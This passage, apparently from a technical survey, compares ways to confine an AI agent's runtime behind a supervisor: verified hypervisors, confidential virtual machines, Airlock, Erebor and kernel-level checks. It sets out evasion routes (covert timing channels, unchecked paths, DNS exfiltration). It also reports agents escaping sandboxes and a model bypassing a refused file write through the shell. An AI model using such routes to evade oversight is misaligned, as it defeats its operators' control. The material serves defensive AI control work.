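If a hypervisor is small enough, its developers can prove that its code is correct. seL4, which can run virtual machines, is a microkernel, meaning that it leaves file systems, drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. According to Heiser, the first proof took 11 person-years and needed 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. The effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so developers have a strong reason to keep the kernel small.

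The main proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the C code behaves only as a formal specification allows. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that this rules out buffer overflows and several other common errors. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality, so programs can't change or learn data without authorisation. These guarantees depend on a correct configuration. If the operator gave the runtime permission to write to the supervisor's memory, seL4 would let it do so, as its specification allows.

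The proofs don't cover every version of the kernel. The table is based on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, with later results from the Foundation's *seL4 News* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Processor | Does the proved version run virtual machines? | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, ordinary kernel | No | Correctness, integrity and confidentiality, down to the compiled code |
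| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor | Yes | Correctness of the C code |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Correctness, integrity and confidentiality of the C code |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Correctness, integrity and confidentiality, down to the compiled code |
| x86-64 | No | Correctness of the C code, except for an optimised path for frequent calls |

seL4's confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm dates from 2026 and makes the Arm version the best choice for separating a runtime from its supervisor. On Intel processors, the proof covers seL4 only as an ordinary kernel, so it gives no assurance about extended page tables.

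The proofs also rest on assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work correctly, and so must several hundred lines of assembly code, the code that manages the processor's caches, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that use DMA must be absent or well behaved. The proofs do not cover the IOMMU or timing leaks. Heiser adds that they apply only to a single core and that Rowhammer would invalidate them. The Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multicore proof for the third quarter of 2028.

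These limits exclude almost any computer that runs a large model. If the runtime has its own GPU, a hostile guest controls a DMA device, and the operator has to rely on unproved IOMMU code to confine it. On a single core, the runtime and supervisor take turns and share the core's private caches and branch predictors, which can leak information between them. Sison (2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors in an earlier study had no instructions for clearing much of this state. Running the two on separate cores would prevent these leaks, but the proofs don't yet cover that arrangement.

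The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the proved code since 2009, though developers have found defects in the code around it. *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash in the version for Intel virtualization, which the proofs don't cover. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), published in July, fixed a more serious flaw in the same version that a hostile guest and its monitor, acting together, could have used to run code in the kernel. It also fixed a crash that affected some proved versions, in cache-handling code that the proofs assume to be correct. Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, and Anthropic had reported a number of the problems it fixed. This record is strong evidence for the proofs, but it is also a good reason not to rely on seL4's reputation when using a version they don't cover.

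Researchers on Yale University's CertiKOS project proved the functional correctness of a kernel called mC2. Unlike the seL4 proofs, this one covers a kernel that runs on several x86 cores at once. Mickens and colleagues cite both projects as evidence that developers can prove a hypervisor free of buffer overflows, memory leaks and functions that never finish, and they recommend such a proof for Guillotine. The mC2 proof also relies on a simplified model of the processor, and it doesn't rule out timing leaks.

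AWS says seL4 and CertiKOS helped inspire its Nitro Isolation Engine, which became generally available in 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 Arm processors. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the rest of the hypervisor can access a virtual machine's memory, registers or devices only through the engine. AWS has proved that the engine keeps each virtual machine's data confidential and unaltered, assuming that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct.

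The proofs cover the main operations for creating, running and removing virtual machines. According to Becker, Chong and colleagues, who worked on them, the models and proofs take up about 330,000 lines but don't yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. A GPU assigned to the runtime would therefore depend on code that AWS has not yet proved correct. An operator could rent one Graviton5 machine for the runtime and another for the supervisor, but the two would have to communicate over a network.

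### Smaller interfaces and faster patches

Abdollahi and colleagues report that AI agents have already escaped from both containers and virtual machines. A defender of ordinary hypervisors could reply that no boundary is perfect, and that keeping the interface small and installing updates promptly makes an escape much less likely.

A small interface protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, because an attacker can't exploit code that they can't reach. A runtime that sends its requests through shared memory needs few virtual devices, and the operator should remove the rest. But removing devices has limited effect on KVM itself. Of the 80 dangerous flaws, only 16 were in virtual devices or in the interfaces for cooperating guests. The other 64 were in code that handles memory, interrupts, instructions and VM exits, and a guest can reach much of that code even without a virtual disk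 or network card. The benefit is probably larger for QEMU, whose own flaws are not in this count.

Fast patching helps only after someone has found a flaw and written a fix. AI tools now find flaws faster than many projects fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the disclosures were recent, and the total covers 680 projects of all kinds, so the percentage doesn't show how quickly hypervisor developers fix flaws.

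Developers of widely used hypervisors may do better than this average. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a blog post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that such models work best on widely used code, including the Linux kernel. Giving vendors early access therefore lets them fix flaws before attackers find them, which should benefit KVM. A specialised hypervisor has less code to search but may have fewer people searching it. The post also warns that an attacker with expert knowledge could use the same models against unusual systems.

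When a serious hypervisor flaw becomes public, a supervisor's operator can also stop the runtime until a fix is ready, which a cloud company usually can't do. A small firm, for example, can probably do without its accounting agent for a day. This doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. In that case, the supervisor's memory is safe only if the supervisor runs on another computer or the processor protects that memory from the hypervisor too.

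## When the host is not trusted: confidential virtual machines

Extended page tables keep a guest out of the memory of the hypervisor and other guests, but they don't keep the hypervisor out of a guest's memory. The hypervisor's own reads and writes don't pass through them. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can therefore add a server to the supervisor's list of permitted addresses, stored at 0x31F402000, without causing an EPT violation. The attacker can also copy the supervisor's passwords or change the registers that the processor saves when the supervisor's guest exits.

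A confidential virtual machine is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the hypervisor, whether that is a dishonest cloud operator or a model runtime that has taken it over. The hypervisor still starts the guest, gives it memory and decides when it runs. But the processor and some trusted firmware stop the hypervisor from reading or changing the guest's private memory and registers. Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own design.

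### Intel TDX

Intel calls its design Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and calls each protected guest a trust domain. Intel software called the TDX Module runs in its own processor mode, between the hypervisor and the trust domains. The hypervisor can call the module's functions but can't read or change its memory.

According to Intel, one bit of each guest-physical address marks it as private or shared. The processor translates shared addresses through ordinary extended page tables, which the hypervisor writes, and private addresses through a separate tree called the Secure EPT. The hypervisor supplies the memory for this tree, but only the TDX Module can edit it.

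The module also records which trust domain owns each physical page, so it would reject a hypervisor request to map the supervisor's page at 0x31F402000 into the runtime's trust domain as private memory. To give a running trust domain more memory, the hypervisor calls the module to add a page, and the trust domain must accept the page before using it.

Each trust domain has its own encryption key. The hypervisor assigns each trust domain a numbered key slot but has no access to the key itself. Data is unencrypted inside the processor, and the memory controllers encrypt it on its way to the memory chips. When an interrupt stops a trust domain, the module saves the register contents in encrypted memory and loads artificial values into the registers before the hypervisor runs.

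### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's current design, SEV-SNP, lets the hypervisor keep writing the second-stage tables but adds a check after them. According to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, the original SEV encrypted a guest's memory, SEV-ES also protected its registers, and SEV-SNP, which arrived with AMD's 2021 server processors, added protection against changes to memory.

Encryption alone doesn't prevent such changes. Suppose the firm removes a server from the supervisor's list. A hypervisor that had copied the encrypted page beforehand could write the old bytes back to the same place. The processor would decrypt them correctly, and the supervisor would permit the server again.

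To prevent this, SEV-SNP uses a Reverse Map Table, with one entry for every 4 KB page of memory that virtual machines may use. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that each entry records the page's owner and the guest-physical address where the owner uses it. After walking the page tables, the processor looks up the final address in this table and blocks any write by software that doesn't own the page. The IOMMU makes the same check for devices. The hypervisor can still read the page but gets only encrypted bytes.

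Without writing to the page, a hypervisor could also switch one guest-physical address back and forth between two physical pages, so that the supervisor's latest change went to one page and its next read came from the other. SEV-SNP therefore marks every newly assigned page as unvalidated, and only the guest can validate it. If the hypervisor substitutes a new page for one that the guest has already validated, the next access causes an exception, so the guest can detect the attack. This defense works only if the guest never validates the same address twice.

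### Arm CCA

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) runs protected guests, called realms, in a separate part of the processor's privilege system. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) writes the realms' stage 2 tables. The hypervisor has to request every change to these tables from the RMM, and hardware checks block the hypervisor from accessing a realm's memory itself.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this replaces about 300,000 lines of trusted hypervisor code with about 27,000 lines in the RMM.

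| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What writes the second-stage tables for private memory | The TDX Module | The hypervisor | The RMM |
| What prevents a false mapping | The TDX Module's record of page owners | The Reverse Map Table and the guest's own validation | The RMM |
| What keeps the host out of private memory | Encryption and a mark on each private page | Encryption, and a ban on writes by anyone but the owner | Hardware checks on memory accesses |

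### Proving to an outsider which supervisor is running

The hypervisor loads the supervisor's guest, so it could load an altered version that approves every request. Attestation lets someone on another computer detect this. Suppose the firm keeps its real passwords on an office computer and wants to release them only to the genuine supervisor. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. While the guest is starting, the trusted firmware computes a hash of its initial contents. Any change to the supervisor's code in those contents changes the hash.
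2. The office computer sends the guest a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The guest creates a pair of encryption keys and asks the firmware for a report. The report contains the hash, the firmware's version, the random number and a fingerprint of the guest's public key.
4. The platform signs the report with a key that the hypervisor can't use.
5. The office computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If both are right, it encrypts the passwords with the guest's public key and sends them.

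AMD derives the signing key from the version numbers of the trusted firmware and a secret in the chip. Old firmware therefore can't produce a newer version's signature, and the firm can refuse to send passwords to a machine with a known flaw.

Attestation identifies the software that started. As Abdollahi and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the software hasn't been compromised since, or that an agent is honest. If the runtime later exploits a bug in the supervisor's code, new reports will still show the correct starting hash. The firm also needs a reliable source for the expected hash, which changes with every update to the supervisor.

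### What the host still controls

**Scheduling.** The host decides when each guest runs. Intel excludes denial of service from its threat model for this reason, and AMD doesn't guarantee a guest any running time either. A hostile host can therefore stop the supervisor, so the rest of the system must refuse requests by default. If the runtime can reach the network only through the supervisor, it can't send accounts.pdf out while the supervisor is stopped. The host's control over scheduling also means an honest operator can always shut down a runtime in a confidential virtual machine.

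An ordinary device can't access a guest's private memory, so the guest has to copy data into shared pages, which the host can read. The guest must encrypt anything confidential first. That works for a network card or disk, but a GPU needs unencrypted data to compute on. Newer extensions let a guest verify a device by attestation before using it, and they protect the path between the two. A model runtime that uses a GPU needs these extensions if the host must not see its data.

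Confidential virtual machines protect memory but not disks. The host can give the supervisor an old copy of its disk, with an outdated list of permitted addresses, and ordinary disk encryption doesn't reveal that the copy is old. To detect this, the supervisor needs a record of the latest version stored where the host can't change it.

**Information about the computer.** A guest normally learns about the processor's features through the hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* warns that if the hypervisor understates the size of a data structure, the guest could reserve too little memory and overflow it. AMD's security processor can check the hypervisor's answers if the guest asks it to.

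The host can track which pages a guest uses, and has more control over timing than another guest would. AMD notes that on its processors, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so a host that can read the ciphertext may learn something without decrypting it. For example, if the supervisor stored each decision at one fixed address, the host might be able to distinguish approvals from refusals.

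These protections also hide the guest from an honest hypervisor. An operator who puts the model runtime in a confidential virtual machine cannot inspect the machine's memory from outside, unless they start the machine in a debugging mode that removes the protection. Airlock accepts this disadvantage in order to keep the host from helping the runtime.

### Airlock: agent and supervisor in separate confidential machines

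Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues described in November 2026, splits NVIDIA's OpenShell between two Arm realms. The workload realm contains the agent, its tools and a small program that forwards its connections. The Airlock realm contains the supervisor, the policies and the real credentials.

If only the supervisor had this protection, a captured hypervisor could still attach a network card to the runtime's guest. Airlock therefore protects the workload machine too and has the RMM restrict it. Each machine gives the RMM a policy that identifies the other by its hash. If the policies match, the RMM maps a shared region into only these two machines. It also removes all memory that the workload shares with the host and blocks further sharing between them. Neither machine nor the host can change the policy afterwards, and the supervisor's attestation report includes it.

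The agent communicates through two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files. Both follow the virtio standard, but the software behind them runs in the Airlock machine instead of on the host. The machines also have to notify each other when data is waiting. Airlock's modified RMM delivers these signals, which the host would deliver with ivshmem, and rejects any that the host tries to forge.

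In Airlock, the workload's whole file system, including accounts.pdf, is a directory in the Airlock machine, on the supervisor's side. When the agent opens the file, the supervisor's side checks the file policy before returning any data. When the agent tries to send the file, the supervisor checks the destination, adds the real credential if the request needs one, and opens the connection. An attacker who captures the workload's kernel can bypass the forwarding program and write anything into the shared memory, but still needs the supervisor to open every connection.

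The file policy seems weaker against such an attacker because its rules depend on which user is making a request, and the workload's kernel supplies the user's identity. A captured kernel could presumably label the agent's request as coming from the system administrator, whose broader rules would then apply. An operator should write the administrator's rules as though the agent could use them.

The supervisor never gives the agent a real password, but the agent could still learn one if a permitted server repeats it in a reply. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest using credentials that are useless to anyone who copies them, such as signatures made with a private key.

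#### An audit log that survives the supervisor

An attacker who took over the supervisor could normally rewrite its log. Airlock limits this by copying records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone later alters a record, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

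A new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger has stored its record, because nobody can recall data after it has left. File accesses don't wait, and the supervisor normally sends their records every two seconds. An attacker who captured the Airlock machine could therefore hide the last few seconds of file activity, as well as unencrypted web requests and address lookups, but not an HTTPS connection made before the capture. Records from after the capture are worthless as evidence, because the attacker can invent them.

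#### Measurements on an emulated platform

Abdollahi and colleagues had no commercial processor with CCA available, so they used the QEMU emulator to check that the design worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small Arm board. Because the board lacks CCA hardware, software emulates the realms. The results approximate Airlock's speed on real CCA hardware but don't show whether that hardware would withstand an attack.

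| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two machines, median | 38.5 microseconds with ivshmem | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and reply, median | 35.3 microseconds within one machine | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256 KB message and reply, median | 171.8 microseconds within one machine | 374.5 microseconds |
| Complete agent task, mean | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
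| Complete agent task with the external ledger, mean | Not applicable | 95.0 seconds |

Signals are faster because they don't involve the host. Large transfers are slower, and socket throughput was 51–70% lower than between two processes in one confidential machine. The slowest transfer still ran at 4.1 gigabits a second, enough to move accounts.pdf in about 0.6 milliseconds. File operations lost at most 14% of their speed, except when a program forced every small write onto the disk, which reduced throughput by 35%.

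The researchers ran 12 benchmark tasks six times in each configuration. The average task time rose by 7% under Airlock, but this figure depends partly on chance because the agent didn't always take the same number of steps. Tasks that mostly used the disk finished 4% sooner, with fewer steps on average. Local work time per step is a better measure of Airlock's overhead, and it rose by 28%, from 1.54 to 1.97 seconds. Users would notice a smaller slowdown because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model.

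The ledger added 259 milliseconds to each new HTTPS connection. A task opened about 15 of these, mostly to call the model, so the total delay was nearly 4 seconds.

The comparison system was also a confidential machine, with OpenShell and the agent together inside it, so the figures measure the overhead of separating the two, not of confidential computing itself. The agent used GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenAI's online service, so no model weights or GPU were on the board. Airlock's measurements therefore apply to the part of the runtime that carries out tool calls. A runtime that also computed the model's outputs would need a protected GPU, which the researchers didn't test.

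#### Airlock's exclusions and the other processors

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service, and failures of the CCA hardware or firmware. They don't promise that the agent will answer correctly or that it won't misuse a server the policy permits. Stored files need separate protection against theft and replacement with old versions, and the researchers tested an early version of it.

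They also don't claim to close every covert channel. The workload can't share memory with the host, but it still causes exits to the host when it reads certain registers of its virtual devices. A runtime cooperating with a captured host could encode data in the values or timing of these accesses, and the host could send the data out. The runtime could also signal the host through contention for shared hardware.

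Airlock adds only 629 lines to the RMM, the most sensitive software in the design. But the supervisor's machine runs Linux, OpenShell and about 8,800 new lines of device, policy and logging code, all of which handle requests from a possibly hostile agent. A bug in any of this software could let the agent take control of the supervisor without attacking CCA.

Intel and AMD would have to help adapt the design to their processors. For TDX, the researchers suggest that the TDX Module could manage the shared memory and the signals. They expect SEV-SNP to be harder. One likely reason is that its Reverse Map Table gives each private page a single owner, so two guests can't share private memory.

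An operator with Intel or AMD servers can still connect two confidential machines through memory that the host can read, if both machines encrypt and authenticate their messages. The host would see their size and timing and could discard them, but it couldn't read accounts.pdf or forge an approval. However, the host could still give the runtime another channel, and preventing that is Airlock's main advantage.

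### Erebor: a sandbox inside one confidential machine

*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) protects private data that a customer sends to an online service running in a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine stops the cloud company from reading the data, but the service's own software could still leak it. Erebor therefore treats the service's program, the guest kernel and the host as untrusted, and runs the program in a sandbox within the virtual machine.

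A small monitor enforces the sandbox. It runs at the same processor privilege level as the guest kernel, so it can't rely on privilege levels to restrict the kernel. Before the kernel starts, the monitor scans it for instructions that could change page tables or other protections, and does not load it if it finds any. The kernel must call the monitor to make such changes. Memory protection keys keep the kernel from accessing the monitor's memory, and another processor feature lets the kernel enter the monitor only at an approved address.

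After the customer's data arrives, the monitor ends the sandboxed program if it makes any system call other than the one that passes data to and from the monitor. The monitor encrypts the result for the customer and pads it to a fixed length so its size reveals nothing.

Five programs ran 4.5–13.2% slower in Erebor than in an ordinary TDX guest. A 7-billion-parameter language model running on CPUs slowed the most. Sandboxes can share read-only data, so eight copies of the language model service needed about 8 GB of memory instead of 36 GB. The prototype lacked one of the planned checks on the kernel's control flow, and it passed data through a debugging interface instead of a network.

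Erebor would suit a model that receives text and returns text. A coding agent couldn't run in it, because its tools constantly make system calls. An operator could put only the model in the sandbox and have a supervisor elsewhere carry out the model's tool calls.

Compared with Airlock, Erebor works on existing Intel servers and needs no changes to the hypervisor or firmware. But its internal boundary depends on the monitor finding every dangerous instruction and checking every kernel request correctly. Two confidential machines have separate kernels and private memory, so a mistake in one machine's kernel doesn't expose the other. Erebor also does not address GPUs or information leaks through timing or shared hardware.

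### AgenTEE: separate parts, but no hostile agent

AgenTEE puts the agent's code, the model and outside applications in separate Arm realms, connected by shared memory that the host can't read. The design is meant to let companies that don't trust one another run their software on the same phone or computer. For example, the model's developer can keep the weights secret from the agent's developer, and both can hide their work from the device's operating system.

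Abdollahi and colleagues tested the separation with two agents and two small models on an emulated platform like Airlock's. Queries took at most 5.2% longer than with two ordinary processes and at most 2.6% longer than with two ordinary virtual machines (medians of nine queries). However, the board was so slow that a chatbot query to a model with about 1 billion parameters took nearly five minutes, which would hide almost any communication delay.

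AgenTEE does not assume that the agent is malicious. It has no supervisor that approves requests, and each realm opens its own encrypted connection to the company that supplied it, so a hostile agent might be able to send accounts.pdf over that connection. The design still helps an operator worried about model theft, because an attacker who captures the agent's realm doesn't get the weights. Airlock could in principle use the same division by running the model in a third machine.

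### Firmware flaws and physical attacks

Confidential virtual machines remove the hypervisor from the trusted computing base for the supervisor's memory, but they add firmware to it. A flaw in that firmware can undo the protection for every guest on the computer. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), by two Google security teams, reported vulnerabilities in the loader that starts installing the TDX Module. One involved hijacking an interrupt as the loader finished. The review includes a remedy for each, so the flaws now matter mainly as evidence that small, carefully designed firmware can still contain serious mistakes.

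*RMPocalypse* (2025) describes a more recent attack, which targets the way AMD processors set up the Reverse Map Table. Until the table is ready, it can't protect any memory, including the memory that holds it. The attack works on every processor generation with SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5, and defeats all of SEV-SNP's guarantees.

Firmware flaws matter even if the operator owns the computer and trusts everyone with physical access to it, because a model runtime that had taken control of the hypervisor could exploit them through software. Operators should therefore install firmware updates promptly and set their attestation checks to reject older versions. Intel's specification lets a host replace the TDX Module while trust domains keep their memory, so an update needn't interrupt the supervisor for long.

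Physical attacks target the memory chips or the connections to them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds to a report that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could read and change a protected guest's data. In memory aliasing, two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one address to get around the protection on the other. AMD does not plan a fix, because its threat model excludes such attacks. SEV-SNP does protect against an attacker who removes the memory chips and tries to read them elsewhere, because their contents are encrypted.

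Intel's promise is less exact. It says that TDX helps protect data from "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks".

According to ksayid, who publishes technical notes on TDX, only one of TDX's two memory protection modes detects changes such as Rowhammer bit flips, and neither stops an attacker with physical access from recording old memory contents and restoring them later.

A model runtime can't physically tamper with the computer, so physical attacks matter mainly when the people running the host are the threat. A firm that keeps its server in a locked room can usually ignore these attacks, but one that rents a server must either trust the provider's staff and premises, even if it doesn't trust the provider's software, or run the supervisor on its own computer.

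## What a supervisor can guarantee from each position

Keeping the model runtime out of the supervisor's memory isn't enough to keep accounts.pdf on the computer. Every request must also go through the supervisor, and the operator needs good reason to believe that the supervisor's checks work. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out these requirements for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

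### Anderson's three conditions

Until then, computer security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine. Anderson assumed a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run any program on the machine. An attacker who has taken over a model runtime is in much the same position.

Anderson's solution was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must meet three conditions:

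1. It is always invoked, so no program can use a resource without the check.
2. It is protected from tampering, so the programs it checks can't change it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the operator exempts a program from the check, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and must also meet the other two conditions. Suppose the firm lets a backup program upload files without the supervisor checking the uploads. The runtime may be able to use that program to send accounts.pdf out, so it needs as much protection and testing as the supervisor.

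Without the third condition, nobody can know whether the mechanism works in every case. Anderson doubted that hiring experts to break into a system could replace this kind of analysis, because if they fail, the system's security is still unknown.

Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own memory, but not while the operating system worked on the program's behalf, so it failed the condition that the check always be invoked. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, though fewer than in even a trimmed Linux kernel, were too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

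The study proposed two ways to do better. One was a new operating system built around a small security kernel. The other was a small control program that would give each user a virtual machine.

### Five places to put the supervisor

The table applies the three conditions to five positions for the supervisor.

| Position | Always invoked? | Protected from tampering? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
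| Library inside the runtime | Only if the runtime calls it | No | Perhaps, but this wouldn't help |
| Outside a language sandbox | Yes, if the sandbox offers no other way out | While the language runtime is correct | The checks may be, but the compiler is large |
| Separate process | Only if the kernel closes every other route | While the shared kernel is correct | The supervisor may be, but Linux isn't |
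| Kernel | Only on the paths that developers have connected to it | While the kernel is correct | Linux isn't, but seL4 is |
| Separate virtual machine | Yes, if the hypervisor provides no other channel | While the hypervisor and the supervisor's own software are correct | Some hypervisors are, but KVM and Xen aren't |

**Library.** A library that shares the runtime's memory and privileges is not a boundary, because an attacker who controls the runtime also controls the library. Rules written in the model's prompt are weaker still. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared common agent defences with Anderson's conditions and found that prompt rules meet none of them. The model may ignore the rules, other text it reads may override them, and nobody can verify how it will respond.

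**Language sandbox.** A runtime for WebAssembly, a program format designed for isolation, compiles each program into machine code that can use only its own memory and call only the functions it has been given. If the supervisor implements those functions, the program can reach files and the network only through the supervisor. But a compiler bug may let the program access the supervisor's memory.

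Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, shows how hard it is to rule out such mistakes. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) lists 12 vulnerabilities, 11 of which the developers found with language models during a three-week search. Two were critical and could let a program escape the sandbox. One was in the compiler's translation rules for 64-bit Arm processors. Researchers had formally verified the rules, but the developers had since changed them without updating the formal model. When they updated it, the verification software found the same bug. Neither critical flaw affected the x86-64 compiler that most production systems have used.

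When the supervisor runs in a separate process, the kernel protects its memory, but the runtime can still make system calls that bypass the supervisor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a supervisor that runs in its own process and forwards tool calls to a tool server. According to the paper, ARM meets all three conditions, but the first holds only if the operator leaves no other path to the tools. On Linux, the operator can close other paths with namespaces, seccomp and Landlock.

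*AgentBouncer* (2026) moves the check closer to the kernel by intercepting the system calls that a tool makes while it runs. A fixed profile decides some of these calls, and a language model decides the rest. AgentBouncer can therefore block one harmful operation hidden in a tool's work and let the others continue, whereas a check on the original tool call would have to allow or refuse them all.

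A supervisor in the kernel can check system calls directly, and an ordinary process can't modify the supervisor without exploiting a flaw. But the supervisor's code runs with full privilege, so a bug in it, such as mishandling a malformed request, may give an attacker control of the whole kernel.

A runtime in a **separate virtual machine** has only the channels that the hypervisor provides, which makes the first condition much easier to check. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent job in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. Three channels connect the virtual machine to the host: one for commands and files, one for outgoing connections, and one that supplies settings when the machine starts.

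Software on the host allows or blocks each command it starts in the machine, each outgoing connection and each changed file the agent returns. It keeps a signed record of these decisions and stops the job if it can't store a required record. It doesn't check programs that the agent starts inside the machine unless they try to use one of these channels.

The third condition is still hard to meet. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code, and testing its input-handling code with malformed data revealed nine problems, which the developers fixed. Ghosh's supervisor also runs on the host, so an operator has to trust the host's kernel.

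### Governed MCP: a supervisor in the kernel

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a supervisor inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard format for tool calls. The agents run as WebAssembly programs, so the design combines a language sandbox with a kernel check.

Each call passes through six checks:

1. The request must have the right format.
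2. The agent must have a high enough trust level to use the tool.
3. The agent must not exceed its rate limit.
4. The request must not contain known attack patterns.
5. A language model must not judge the request dangerous with more than 90% confidence.
6. The request must comply with 12 fixed rules.

The five checks that don't use a model take 11.3 microseconds in total, including the log entry. The model check takes 332 to 556 milliseconds, depending on the model, or roughly 30,000 to 50,000 times as long. Son measured these model times under an ordinary operating system. In Anima OS, with a different set of prompts, the model check averaged 2.6 seconds.

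The kernel runs one model check at a time, so at 358 milliseconds each it can handle about 2.8 calls a second. This is enough for a single agent, whose calls are usually seconds apart, but several busy agents would have to queue.

Son tested the system on 101 tool calls he had written and labelled himself. It blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model check, it blocked only 10 of the dangerous calls. The model check therefore accounts for most of the dangerous calls blocked, but nobody can analyse the model completely. Putting the model in the kernel protects it from the runtime but does not make its judgements easier to verify.

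The Anima OS kernel has about 194,000 lines of Rust, so it doesn't meet Anderson's third condition either. Son accepts that a hypervisor would protect better against an attacker who knew of a flaw in the WebAssembly compiler, and suggests that Governed MCP could run inside a virtual machine.

### Counting the paths

An earlier version of Son's paper said that Governed MCP covered all 123 paths from agents to the system. The 2026 revision withdraws that claim and gives a new inventory.

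| Type of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Not yet checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for WebAssembly programs | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The six unchecked system calls can reach protected resources, for example to store data or send messages. A WebAssembly agent can't make system calls, so these gaps matter only for ordinary programs. If an operator moved the accounting agent out of WebAssembly to run ordinary tools, the checks would no longer cover everything the agent could do.

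Of the 49 paths that need a check, 43 (88%) have one. That percentage is a poor measure of security because the attacker chooses the path. If one unchecked path leads to the internet, the runtime can send accounts.pdf through it no matter how well the supervisor guards the others. An operator therefore has to list every path and find out what checks each one.

Li and colleagues found gaps of this kind in widely used coding agents. In Gemini CLI, the file tool refused to write outside the project's directory even with approval prompts turned off, but the shell tool had no such restriction. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the shell to write the file outside the directory, in four of them after the file tool had refused. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that where a system enforces its rules determines which operations it can observe and which effects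 it can prevent.

A model can also get out through supporting services. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because the network filter didn't cover DNS. OpenAI had already reduced its models' connections after the July incident, but had kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own testing agents then found weaknesses in almost every remaining service. Tracekit Box closes the DNS path by looking up addresses on the host, so the virtual machine never sends a DNS request.

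Suppose the accounting runtime has its own virtual machine and GPU. Its inventory might look like this:

| Path out of the runtime's guest | What restricts it |
|---|---|
| Request buffer | The supervisor copies and checks every message |
| Reply page | Extended page tables (EPT) make it read-only for the runtime |
| Doorbell | It carries only a signal, and the supervisor can limit how often it accepts one |
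| GPU | The IOMMU confines it to the guest's memory, and the hardware blocks transfers to other devices |
| Remaining virtual devices | The hypervisor or its helper must handle hostile input |
| Calls and exits to the hypervisor | The hypervisor must handle hostile input |

If the model and its supervisor ran as two processes, the inventory would be much longer than with extended page tables. It would have to list every permitted system call, every file and socket the runtime can open, and every open file it inherits at the start. Neither inventory would reveal a covert channel through shared hardware.

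An operator who uses an online model must also account for the connection to the model's provider. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) treat this connection as internal to the agent and assume that the provider doesn't help the attacker. But if the agent reads accounts.pdf, the contents will usually go to the provider as part of the model's input. Running the model on the firm's own computer removes this path.

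### Red Hat's test of three configurations

Red Hat compared a virtual machine, a policy sandbox and a combination of the two in July 2026. The testers ran the same coding agent, with the same language model, in three configurations:

- The first used Kata, which runs a container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Nothing restricted where the agent could send data.
- The second used NVIDIA's OpenShell in an ordinary container that shared the host's kernel. OpenShell allowed connections only to the server that ran the language model.
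- The third ran OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

In one attack, the testers imitated an agent that had obeyed instructions planted in a code change. They tried to send the agent's settings, which can include passwords and keys, to a server they controlled. They ran the command themselves instead of waiting for the model to be fooled, so the result depended only on the sandbox.

The other attack used Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that lets a process alter the cached contents of files. The testers targeted a harmless text file, then started a new container on the same computer to see whether the change had spread.

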